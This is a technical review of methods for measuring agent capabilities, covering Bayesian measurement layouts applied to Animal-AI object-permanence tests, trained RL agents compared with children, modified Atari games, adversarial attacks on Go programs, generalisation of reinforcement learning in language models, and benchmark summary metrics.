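Team B used a measurement layout, a Bayesian network that connects three kinds of variables. The first describes the demands of a task instance, such as how far away the reward is. The second describes the agent's abilities, its biases and how erratic it is. The third consists of intermediate results, such as the probability that the agent gets past a ramp. The network uses these to calculate a final probability of passing.

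The basic component compares an ability with a demand on the same scale. If an agent has a memory of $m$ seconds and the reward is out of sight for $t$ seconds, the probability that the agent remembers it is $\sigma(m - t)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. The probability is one half when ability equals demand and approaches 1 as ability rises further above demand. For obstacles that are either present or absent, such as ramps, the ability is the probability of getting past one.

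The layout multiplies these probabilities, because the abilities can't replace each other. Good eyesight is no help to an agent that cannot climb the ramp. With $P_{OP}$ for object permanence, $P_{nav}$ for navigation and $P_{vis}$ for vision, the probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-\lambda)\, P_{OP}\, P_{nav}\, P_{vis} + \lambda \nu, \qquad P_{OP} = \sigma(m-t)\,\sigma(o - 4k).$$

Here $o$ is the agent's object-permanence ability and $k$ is the number of alternative hiding places. The factor 4 is the longest time in seconds that a reward stays hidden. The noise level $\lambda$ is the weight of unexplained influences, and $\nu$ is one minus the agent's average success rate. If nothing hides the reward, $P_{OP}$ is 1.

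A hypothetical agent faces a task with three cups, only one of them correct, and a ramp but no lava. The reward has a size of 3, is 20 units away and is hidden for 2 seconds.

| Requirement | Ability | Demand | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 | 2 | $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ |
| Object permanence | 12 | $4 \times 2 = 8$ | $\sigma(4) = 0.98$ |
| Walking on flat ground | 25 | 20 | $\sigma(5) = 0.99$ |
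| Ramp | 0.9 | Present | 0.90 |
| Vision | 5 | $5 - 3 = 2$ | $\sigma(3) = 0.95$ |

The product is 0.74. With a noise level of 0.1 and an average success rate of 60%, the predicted probability of passing is $0.9 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.70$. If the agent faces four holes instead of three cups and all else is equal, the demand on object permanence rises to 12 and the prediction drops to 0.38. With twelve holes, the prediction is 0.04, all of it from the noise term. If the reward stays visible, the prediction is 0.81.

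Team B had to infer abilities from results. The layout starts with prior distributions that favour no particular level for most abilities. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to combinations of ability levels that make the observed passes and failures likely. An exact solution is impractical with so many variables, so a program samples many combinations in proportion to their probability. The estimate of each ability is its mean across the sample, and the standard deviation indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

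According to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), most of these formulas are closely related to item response theory, the standard statistical model behind many exams. Item response theory infers the difficulty of each question from many people's results. A measurement layout instead takes the demands from a description of the task, so researchers can assess one agent without comparing it with others. But somebody has to know in advance which features of a task make it hard.

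Burden and colleagues first tried a simpler layout with two abilities, navigation and vision. They applied it to 68 real entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, an open competition in the same simulator, using 69 task instances.

 

Entrants could build their agents by any method, and Burden and colleagues knew nothing about the designs. Two entries, "Thursday" and "MadStorks", had similar success rates of 30% and 28%, but their estimated navigation abilities were 0.71 and 0.39, on a scale up to 5.3. According to the layout, Thursday's low success rate is partly due to a strong tendency to move right. Burden and colleagues treat the difference in ability as real, but the standard deviations of the estimates are 0.50 for Thursday and 0.33 for MadStorks, so it may be due to chance. They turned to simulated agents because they could not check the estimates for real entries.

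### Equal scores with different causes

Agents 6 and 19 both pass about 53% of instances, but agent 6 fails at lava, while agent 19 can do only the basic and chick tasks. The layout produced quite different profiles for them. It estimated agent 6's ability to handle lava at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and all its other abilities near their maximum. Team B correctly concluded that agent 6 had object permanence and a problem with lava. The layout estimated agent 19's ability to use ramps at 0.01, and Team B concluded that this agent had trouble with ramps and no object permanence.

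Burden and colleagues also used the layout to forecast results. They fitted it to 80% of the instances and predicted the remaining 20%. To score the forecasts, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $f_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who knows only that an agent passes a share $p$ of instances does best by predicting $p$ every time, which gives an expected score of $p(1-p)$, or 0.249 for a success rate of 53%.

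The layout scored 0.067 for agent 6 and 0.056 for agent 19. The score for agent 6 is about as good as possible. The agent's success rate implies that about half the instances contain lava, and even a forecaster who knew its exact rule would expect a score of about 0.07, because chance decides the rest. Agent 19's results involve no chance, so a forecaster who knew its rule would score 0.

The layout predicted success better than the average success rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. Two of those five were agents 1 and 5, which have the same success rate on every instance, so knowing the layout could not improve the prediction. Burden and colleagues suggest that there were too few instances to move the estimates up to these two agents' high success rates. The formula may also be responsible, because even at the highest memory ability in the paper's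 stated range, 4.4 seconds, an agent that has to remember a reward for 4 seconds has a predicted chance of success of only $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$, even if it never forgets anything.

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, by the group's own assessment, and did best with the reference and Achilles heel agents. Its errors often came from features that the layout left out. For example, Agent 8 usually fails when the object hiding the reward is bright green, but the layout had no variable for colour, and Team B reported a slight weakness with lava.

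Some mistakes came from how the layout defines object permanence. Agent 18 has object permanence but gets confused when there are many hiding places. In the layout, the number of hiding places counts as a demand on object permanence, so Team B gave the agent a low score for that ability. Burden and colleagues consider this inference plausible, and it is hard to call it simply wrong without first deciding whether coping with many hiding places is part of object permanence.

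They also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square error for object permanence was 0.28 over all agents and 0.13 over the 13 agents whose rules used only features in the layout. For ramps, it was 0.38 and 0.27. If true abilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29. The estimates are therefore much more useful when the layout contains the right features.

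### A good forecast from a wrong explanation

Agent 23 can do cup tasks and basic tasks and fails everything else. The layout's Brier score for it was 0.012, its best for any agent, compared with 0.250 for the average success rate. Yet Team B concluded that the agent struggled with platforms and had weak object permanence, neither of which is part of Team A's rule.

The layout had a variable for platforms but none for the task family. According to Burden and colleagues, the cup tasks are the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. "Fails at platforms" and "fails outside the cup family" therefore predict the same results for the hidden-object tests, so Bayes' rule cannot separate them, as in the two-door example. Given the available variables, Team B's conclusion was, as Burden and colleagues put it, "not an unreasonable assessment".

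The mistake would show up in a different battery. If the three cups were on platforms, the layout would predict that agent 23 almost always fails, but by Team A's rule it would always pass. The Brier score would then be close to 1, the worst possible value. Burden and colleagues argue that a layout's forecasts, unlike an average success rate, should hold up when the mix of instances changes. That is reasonable if the layout captures the real cause of failure, but for agent 23 it captured only a feature that accompanied the cause in this battery. A low Brier score on held-out instances can't distinguish the two cases, because those instances come from the same battery.

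The other agents that always pass or always fail show how much the verdict depended on which family an agent could not do.

| Agent | Can do | Success rate | Brier score, average | Brier score, layout | Estimated object permanence | Team B's verdict on object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Chick | 53% | 0.249 | 0.056 | 23 ± 14 | No |
| 21 | Grid | 44% | 0.249 | 0.156 | 25 ± 23 | Low confidence |
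| 23 | Cups | 51% | 0.250 | 0.012 | 33 ± 11 | Maybe |
| 25 | Chick, grid | 73% | 0.204 | 0.149 | 50 ± 1.4 | Yes |
| 27 | Cups, grid | 71% | 0.192 | 0.084 | 50 ± 1.5 | Low confidence |
| 29 | Chick, cups | 80% | 0.152 | 0.098 | 12 ± 0.3 | No |

Agents 25, 27 and 29 can each solve two of the three task families, but Team B gave them three different verdicts. Agent 29, which has the highest success rate of the six agents, got a "no". The grid has the most hiding places, so its tasks place the highest demand on object permanence when demand is defined by the layout. Agents 25 and 27 pass the grid tasks and get the maximum score, although each fails another family completely. Agent 29 fails the grid tasks, and its estimate of 12 equals the demand of a grid with four holes.

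Team B seems to have paid too little attention to the standard deviations. Before any results are included, the layout treats all values of object permanence between 0 and 48.4 as equally likely. This distribution has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 14, almost the same as the estimate for agent 19. The agent's supposed problem with ramps already explained most of its failures, so the results added almost no information about its object permanence, and "unknown" would have been a better verdict than "no".

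Agent 21's estimate of 25 ± 23 is uninformative in a different way. On a scale of this length, the standard deviation can be that large only if most of the probability is near the two ends, where the agent has either almost none of the ability or nearly all of it. The agent finds a reward in one of twelve holes but not behind one of three walls. In the layout, more hiding places always make a task harder, so no level of object permanence fits both results.

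### What the success rates imply about the controls

Team A writes that agent 23 "fails the other instances" outside the cup and basic tasks. These failures include the control tasks, because the agent's reported success rate is 51%. It would get that rate by passing 598 cup instances and 521 basic ones out of 2,188 and failing everything in the other two families. If it failed only the hidden-object tests in those families, it would fail 227 instances and pass about 90%.

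The same calculation probably explains why the instance counts do not add up. If the total of 2,188 is right, the chick family has 639 instances, of which 603 are controls, not the stated 1,195. The expected success rates of agents 19, 21, 25, 27 and 29 are then 53%, 43%, 73%, 71% and 80%, all within a percentage point of the reported rates. The total is therefore probably right, and the stated number of chick controls is probably wrong.

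An agent that fails even when it can see the reward does not meet the third condition for context-specific competence, success in the control tasks of both families, so its failures are not evidence that it lost track of a hidden object. Complete failure in the cup family is also worse than guessing, because an agent that reached the walls and chose one at random would be right a third of the time. If a real agent produced these results, a tester should first look for an obstacle unrelated to hidden objects, as Team B did.

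A version of agent 23 that passed all the controls would be a fairer test of the method. It would succeed in control tasks with platforms, so platforms could not explain its failures. The battery includes controls to rule out such explanations, but Team A's rules made the controls useless for the context-specific agents.

### The fraudsters

Agent 15 passes 99% of all instances, and Team B judged that it had object permanence and no weakness. Agent 16 follows the same strategy with some random errors and passes 94%. Team B judged that it had object permanence and a slight bias to the left.

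The battery made this mistake likely because only 36 of its 586 instances that require object permanence are chick tasks. An agent that failed all 36 could still pass 94% of the hidden-object tests. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well in the other families.

More weight may not be necessary, though, if the layout includes "goes to where it last saw the reward" as a possible explanation. An agent using this strategy would certainly fail three chick tasks in which it leads to the wrong place, while an agent with object permanence and a success rate of 95% would fail all three with a probability of $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. A few well-chosen instances can therefore reveal that an agent is using the strategy instead of object permanence, but only if someone has thought of the strategy beforehand. Team B's layout had no variable for it, so it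 could attribute the rare failures only to noise or some other weakness.

### How far the results can be trusted

The 30 agents are lists of success rates, with no policies, observations or training. The study therefore tests whether an analyst can recover a known pattern from results, but it doesn't show that training produces agents like these. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* addresses that question by testing trained agents and children on hidden-object and control tasks. Real results may also be harder to analyse. Team A's agents pass or fail each instance independently, whereas a real agent that gets stuck at one kind of corner will fail in every instance that has one.

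The blind design is a strength because Team B could not adjust its layout to fit the answers. Team A also gave more than half of the agents features that the layout did not contain. If it had used only features from the layout, the method would have looked much more accurate, and nobody would have noticed the problem with agent 23. However, the two teams were co-authors who knew the battery, and they graded the verdicts themselves.

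Several details of the paper contradict each other:

- The main text says that agent 23 passes 10% of instances outside the cup family, while the table of agents says that it fails them. The table is probably right. A 10% success rate there would raise the overall rate from 51% to 56%, and even a perfect forecaster would then expect a Brier score of about 0.04, well above the reported 0.012.
- According to the table, agent 7 usually fails if there is lava or a red object that hides the reward. But it passes 85% of instances, and agent 6, which fails only at lava, passes 53%. The results must come from a different rule.
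- The main text multiplies the number of hiding places by the time the reward is hidden. The formula in the appendix always multiplies by 4.
- Some estimates of object permanence are 50, although the stated maximum is 48.4.

The 2,188 instances and the Brier scores above come from the 2023 text of the paper. There is also a revised version, so anyone who quotes these figures should say which version they come from.

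### Later uses of the method

Tešić and colleagues applied measurement layouts to agents from the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams submitted agents for games of cooperation and competition. The organisers tested the final entries on 51 held-out scenarios. Each scenario combines a physical setting, called a substrate, with a group of other players. Tešić and colleagues described each scenario by the cooperative abilities it demands and inferred a profile for each entry.

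The highest-scoring entries were more likely than others to do well in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The contest's organisers reported that the winner had used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams had targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. This resembles the case of the fraudsters, but here the substitute strategy was easier to uncover because the scenarios differed enough in whether they required cooperation.

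They recommend that future layouts treat the substrate as a possible source of bias. Team B lacked a similar variable for agent 23. With the task family as an input, a layout can directly represent "succeeds only in cup tasks". It still needs instances, such as cups on platforms, that separate the family from its usual features, because otherwise either could explain the agent's results.

Tešić and colleagues also argue that a capability belongs to the system and should not change with the selection of test tasks. They criticise ordinary regression models because the coefficients change with that selection. The results for agent 23 suggest that estimates from a measurement layout can also change, since adding cup tasks with platforms would have changed the agent's estimated ability to handle platforms.

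*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from simulated arenas to office work. The researchers profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including working memory and the understanding of objects and space. A language model used experts' written criteria to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability existing benchmark questions demand. The researchers inferred each system's capabilities from its answers to these questions. Like Burden and colleagues, they first checked the method on synthetic agents.

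Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can plan around failures they expect. To match systems to jobs, they asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability is for their work. The resulting score indicates how well a system's strengths fit a job, but not whether the system is good enough to do it. They therefore recommend using the score to choose which systems to try, not to replace a trial.

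## What trained agents do when the task family changes

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents and compared them with 30 children. They used the same three families of hidden-object tests that Burden and colleagues had used on simulated agents. The best score by any trained agent in any family was about 25%, so none had context-specific object permanence, which would require reliable success in at least one family. The agents' results on the control tasks were much more uneven.

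### Ten trained agents and 30 children

Half of the agents used PPO and the other half Dreamer-v3, which also learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict future states from past ones. Each algorithm produced one agent from each of five training programmes:

1. the basic tasks only (2 million steps)
2. the basic tasks and 300 control tasks (4 million)
3. the basic tasks and all the control tasks (8 million)
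4. the basic tasks, 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-object tests (6 million)
5. the basic tasks, all the control tasks and 300 hidden-object tests (10 million)

Voudouris and colleagues then ran every agent on 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 require object permanence. They added two kinds of reference agent for comparison. One acts at random. The other has no memory and follows fixed rules, such that it approaches any reward it sees, turns away from lava and walks around walls. They would count an agent's results as robust evidence of object permanence only if it beat both.

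The table shows the percentage of tasks that the children and some of the agents passed. The "visible" tasks are the controls, and the "hidden" tasks test object permanence.

| | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0 | 28.3 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 |
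| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-following agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

Dreamer 3 did as well as the children on the grid controls, with 70.42%, but it passed only 5.73% of the grid tests. It had trained on all the control tasks, so its control score doesn't measure performance on new tasks. Dreamer 1 allows a cleaner comparison because it had trained only on the basic tasks, and both versions of the grid were new to it. It passed 44% with the reward visible and 4% with the reward hidden. If the grids with 4, 8 and 12 holes are equally common, an agent that always dropped into a random hole would pass about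 15% of the tests, more than either Dreamer agent did.

Dreamer 3 seems to do better on the chick tests, where it passed 21.43%, but the rule-following agent, which has no memory, passed 49%. Voudouris and colleagues point out that an agent could also pass many of these tests by always walking behind the largest wall. This strategy is useless in the other two families, since the three walls in the cup tests are equally wide and the grid has no walls. Even a high score on the chick tests alone is therefore weak evidence of object permanence.

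Dreamer 3 passed none of the 1,512 cup tests. This is very little evidence about how it handles hidden objects, because it also failed almost 99% of the cup controls, where it could see the reward the whole time. Its more basic ability to reach a visible reward varied between families. After training on all three, it succeeded in 70% of the grid controls, 41% of the chick controls and 1% of the cup controls. The cup controls are hard but possible, since the rule-following agent passed 42% of them.

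The scores on the basic tasks fell just as sharply. Dreamer 1 passed 80% of them and Dreamer 3 only 18%, although both had trained on the full set. Forgetting may explain the drop, since the step counts fit a schedule in which agents trained on the basic tasks first and then on each further batch for 2 million steps.

Agents from the first three training programmes never had a reason to learn about hidden rewards, but those from the fourth and fifth had practised on 300 hidden-object tests. Dreamer 4 still passed only 7% of the cup tests, about the same as the random agents. Dreamer 5 and PPO 5, which had the longest and broadest training, passed less than 2% of all tasks, while the random agents passed 9%.

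The study is too small to show which programme works best. Each combination of programme and algorithm had only one agent, so an unlucky training run could account for any single row of the table. Training was also short, with even the longest programme running for fewer than half the steps of the standard Procgen protocol. Voudouris and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to the settings and training programmes they used. They also did not correct their significance tests for the many comparisons, which matters for small differences. For example, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 beat the rule-following agent on the grid tests by 5.7% to 3.9%, a gap of about four tests out of 192.

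The children, aged four to seven, passed 73.63% of their tasks, compared with 42.79% for the rule-following agent and 20.16% for Dreamer 3, the best of the trained agents. These totals aren't directly comparable because the children and the agents played different mixes of tasks. The children played about 50 tasks (the paper gives 51, but its breakdown adds up to 49), and 38 of these were hidden-object tests. Almost half of the agents' tasks came from the cup family, which the children found hardest. If the children had the same success rate on each type of task across the agents' full set, they would pass about 66%, still far more than any agent.

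The children's results also show that many failures in this simulator have nothing to do with object permanence. Children of this age know that hidden things still exist, yet they failed about four in ten of the cup tests. They did worse on their one cup control, with 47%, though the difference was not significant. That control was in a tutorial they could repeat as often as they liked. Success rose with age, from 68% among the six four-year-olds to 86% among the three seven-year-olds, perhaps because older children are better with a game controller.

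Researchers have since used Animal-AI to test language models too. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let several language models that accept images control the agent without further training. The models completed some of the tasks, but children outperformed them. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so its results are not a guide to current systems.

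### Easier versions of familiar games

An agent may score worse in a new task family only because the tasks there are harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, excluded this explanation by making the new tasks easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes Atari games by editing the game's memory while it runs. The researchers took agents trained on the original games and tested them on simplified versions without further training. Agents of several designs performed much worse on the simplified versions.

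On the paper's web page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) give two examples. In a game where the player must cross a busy road, agents fail when the cars stop moving, a change that would make the game easier for a person. In Pong, agents miss the ball when the opposing paddle is easier to beat.

Simplification makes a drop in score easier to interpret. Let $V$ be the agent's expected return in the original game and $M$ the best achievable one, and let $V'$ and $M'$ be the same quantities in the simplified game. If every way of scoring in the original still works, then $M' \ge M$, and

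$$M' - V' \;\ge\; M - V' \;=\; (M - V) + (V - V').$$

The left side is the agent's regret in the simplified game, and $M - V$ is its regret in the original. The agent's regret therefore rises by at least as much as its score falls. This would not follow in a harder game, since the best achievable score might fall too.

The argument depends on the simplified games really being easier, which Blüml and colleagues checked by having people play both versions of 15 games. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) Human scores fell only in Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The changes may have made those two games harder in a way the designers overlooked, so a drop in an agent's score there is weaker evidence. In the other 13 games, the agents often failed to cope with changes that people handled.

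The failures are common but not universal, since some agents improved on some variants. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because people bring a lifetime of experience with roads and balls and keep learning during the test, while the agent's policy is frozen. This affects what one can conclude about human and machine intelligence in general, but not the finding that the agents' scores dropped.

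In October 2026 the same group published *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026), which rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. An agent that learns from the screen image can finish 100 million training steps in under an hour. *JAXtari* also allows a larger set of changes than HackAtari, which can mostly only switch things off, such as the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo. Researchers can now also move the ladders in that game, swap the images of objects or change what earns points.

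Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the unmodified games, with three random seeds and 10 million steps each, and then tested them on modified versions. Performance fell in most combinations of game and modification. In several games, agents that learn from images failed after changes that only simplified the game or altered how objects looked.

The researchers summarise the results with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the values. This keeps a few extreme games from dominating, but it also leaves out the worst collapses and the rare improvements. They also report the average size of the change regardless of direction, and interpret its distance from zero as a sign of consistent collapse. Random variation in either direction also pushes that average above zero, so the signed average, which was also negative, is better evidence.

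Delfosse and colleagues warn that the modifications don't all test the same thing. Some turn bonuses into penalties. If a penalty looks exactly like the old bonus, the agent can't see the change, so the failure is the fault of the test, as with the two grey doors. An average over all modifications mixes these cases with simplifications, where the agent clearly could have succeeded. Games that agents barely learn are also of little use here, because there is little performance to lose. PPO, for example, makes hardly any progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

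Even a small change to a game can create a new context for a trained agent. Delfosse and colleagues write that agents cannot simply move from one simulator of a game to another, because small differences in timing or random numbers are enough to upset a policy. They therefore compared their new versions of the games with the originals by training new agents in both and checking that the learning curves were similar. Although finished policies do not carry over between simulators, the agents trained in each version found the same shortcuts, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

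### Failures that averages hide

The Atari researchers chose their modifications by hand, but a computer can also search for contexts in which an agent fails. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view. On average, the agents did as well as people in mazes generated by a program. Ruderman and colleagues then optimised the maze layout to make the agents fail. They found mazes in which an agent never reached the goal, some of them surprisingly simple.

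If the mazes an agent fails on are rare, random testing can easily miss them, just as a random draw of training levels can miss a rare task family. The agent's high average score then doesn't show how it will perform on mazes built differently.

Mazes where one agent failed often caused other agents to fail too, even those with a very different network design, so the failures were probably not quirks of individual networks. The agents may have shared a weakness because they learned from similar mazes. Searching for mazes that cause failures shows that failures exist but not how often they would occur in practice, though striking examples can make them seem common.

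In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the context, and it can search for situations in which the agent fails. KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat it.

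The attacker's most effective method is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late, and it loses every stone in the ring. Strong players rarely build such rings against each other, so few had presumably come up in KataGo's games against itself. The attacker also beat other leading Go programs this way without further training, and human experts learned to carry out the method without a computer's help.

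The weakness was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-constructed positions that resembled the attack, training attackers and defenders in alternation over many rounds, and replacing the type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat the repaired program.

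Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. So the repaired programs had learned to handle the particular rings in their training but still could not tell in general when a ring is in danger. Human players, who are far weaker overall, have no special difficulty with this. This failure is an unusually clear case of narrow learning, because the rules of Go never change and the missing knowledge is easy to state.

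### Reinforcement learning for language models

Maze agents and Go programs learn everything they can do from training in one environment. A language model, however, has already learned from an enormous range of text before its reinforcement learning begins. This training typically rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and it may help or harm the model's performance in other subjects.

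In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to the other tasks.

These models differ in many ways besides the subject of their training, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The improvement from reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, often made it lose some general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

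This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where agents that learned only from their own recent behaviour developed bad habits. But the maze agents had to acquire all their knowledge from the paths they took, while the language model already had broad knowledge and mainly needed to keep it. Training such a model on its own answers changes it less than training it to imitate somebody else's.

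*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares training on one domain with training on several, using 92,000 problems assembled from six domains.

| Domain tested | Effect of reinforcement learning in other domains |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding, science | Improves readily |
| Logic puzzles, simulation, tables | Little gain without training in the same domain |

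Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the text that models are trained on before reinforcement learning. That text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice on almost any reasoning task can bring out this knowledge. Much less of it resembles the problems in the other three domains, so the model has to learn something new there. If this is right, a gain in a domain that reinforcement learning didn't cover often comes from better use of existing knowledge rather than the transfer of a new skill. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier that are much smaller than the leading ones, and results may well differ in models whose training covers more domains.

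### The same model with two interfaces

Language models now also act as agents in unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A language model can play only through a harness, the software that gives it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's context.

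The harness can greatly change a model's score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (here, the text it can take into account at one time).

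Astra got nearly full marks when its past observations were managed differently, so much of the shortfall in its lower score came from the interface. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Astra could not work out many of the games, but the higher score makes that unlikely. Similarly, a person may be unable to follow a triply nested sentence without pencil and paper.

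There is also a case for the lower score, because keeping track of what one has tried is part of working out an unfamiliar game. Software that helps with this may be doing some of the work the games are meant to test. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the Standard score as the one for comparing models, but someone who wants to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products might reasonably prefer the other. Both scores describe a model together with a harness, which is similar to how Barack and Jaegle would see it.

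Scores on the benchmark also show that failure in a task family need not be permanent. According to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at the March release, 0.50%. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, and Astra's 62.7% followed in September.

These scores come from different models, so they do not show that any one agent overcame its limits, or how the later models improved. Developers may have made the later models better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, or may have trained them on similar games once the benchmark was known. In the second case, the games were no longer fully held out, and the models could again score very low on another family of games without instructions.

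## Measuring competence that varies between task families

A benchmark score combines the results of many tasks into one number, and whether an agent looks competent can depend on which summary is used. The two-door policies are useful for comparing summaries because we know their exact success rates. In families A, B and C, "go left" has success rates of 1, 0 and 0.5, and "go green" has success rates of 1, 1 and 0.5.

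### Summaries of the two policies

The table shows six measures for both policies. In the "equal" columns, the three families have the same weight. In the "mostly A" columns, A makes up 90% of episodes, and B and C make up 5% each.

| Measure | "Go left", equal | "Go green", equal | "Go left", mostly A | "Go green", mostly A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over contexts | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.925 | 0.975 |
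| Worst family | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of contexts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Maximum regret | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of contexts with a success rate above 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Success in all of four attempts | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The average is the score $J$ from the formal model. When most episodes come from A, the two averages differ by only 0.05, so "go left" looks only slightly flawed even though it fails in every episode of B. The average is the right measure for someone who knows how often each kind of task will come up and cares only about the total. If the mix of tasks changes after the test, the measured average no longer applies.

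A list of success rates by family shows where an agent succeeds and fails, and lets readers apply their own weights. The success rate in the worst family highlights the biggest gap, but it depends on how the families are defined. If A and B were equally common and counted as one family, "tasks with a green door", "go left" would succeed in half of that family's episodes. Both policies would then have a worst-family rate of 0.5.

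Chance also distorts the worst-family rate when there are many families. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in each of 20 families, and a tester runs ten episodes per family. The agent has a 77% chance of succeeding in seven or fewer episodes in at least one family. The tester can avoid this error by using one batch of episodes to find the weakest family and a new batch to measure it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the contexts with the lowest expected returns, taking just enough of them for their weights to add up to a share $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 100\%$ this is the ordinary average, and at a very small $\alpha$ it is the return in the worst context. When A dominates, the worst 10% for "go left" consists of B and C, which gives 0.25. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the result is 0, so it depends heavily on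 the tester's choice of $\alpha$. CVaR can also be applied to single episodes instead of contexts, but then it also reflects bad luck. With equal weights, "go green" loses the coin toss in a sixth of all episodes, so the mean of its worst 10% of episodes is 0, the same as for "go left".

Maximum regret is an agent's largest regret in any context. It needs no weights, and it doesn't count the coin toss in C against "go green". But it doesn't measure how common failure is, so an agent that fails in one obscure context and an agent that fails everywhere can both have a maximum regret of 1.

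A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores instead of one number. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it for results from $M$ tasks with $N$ training runs each. For every threshold $\tau$, the profile gives the share of runs that score above it:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs that score above } \tau}{MN}.$$

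With equal weights, the curve for "go left" starts at 2/3, falls to 1/3 at a threshold of 0.5 and reaches 0 at 1. The curve for "go green" starts at 1, falls to 2/3 at 0.5 and is higher than the "go left" curve at every threshold below 1. The area under each curve is the average score.

The profile leaves out which tasks produced which scores. The "go left" policy succeeds in A and fails in B, and a policy that always opens the right door does the opposite. With equal weights, the two have identical profiles and score the same on every other measure in the table. Only the list of success rates by family shows which policy succeeds in which family.

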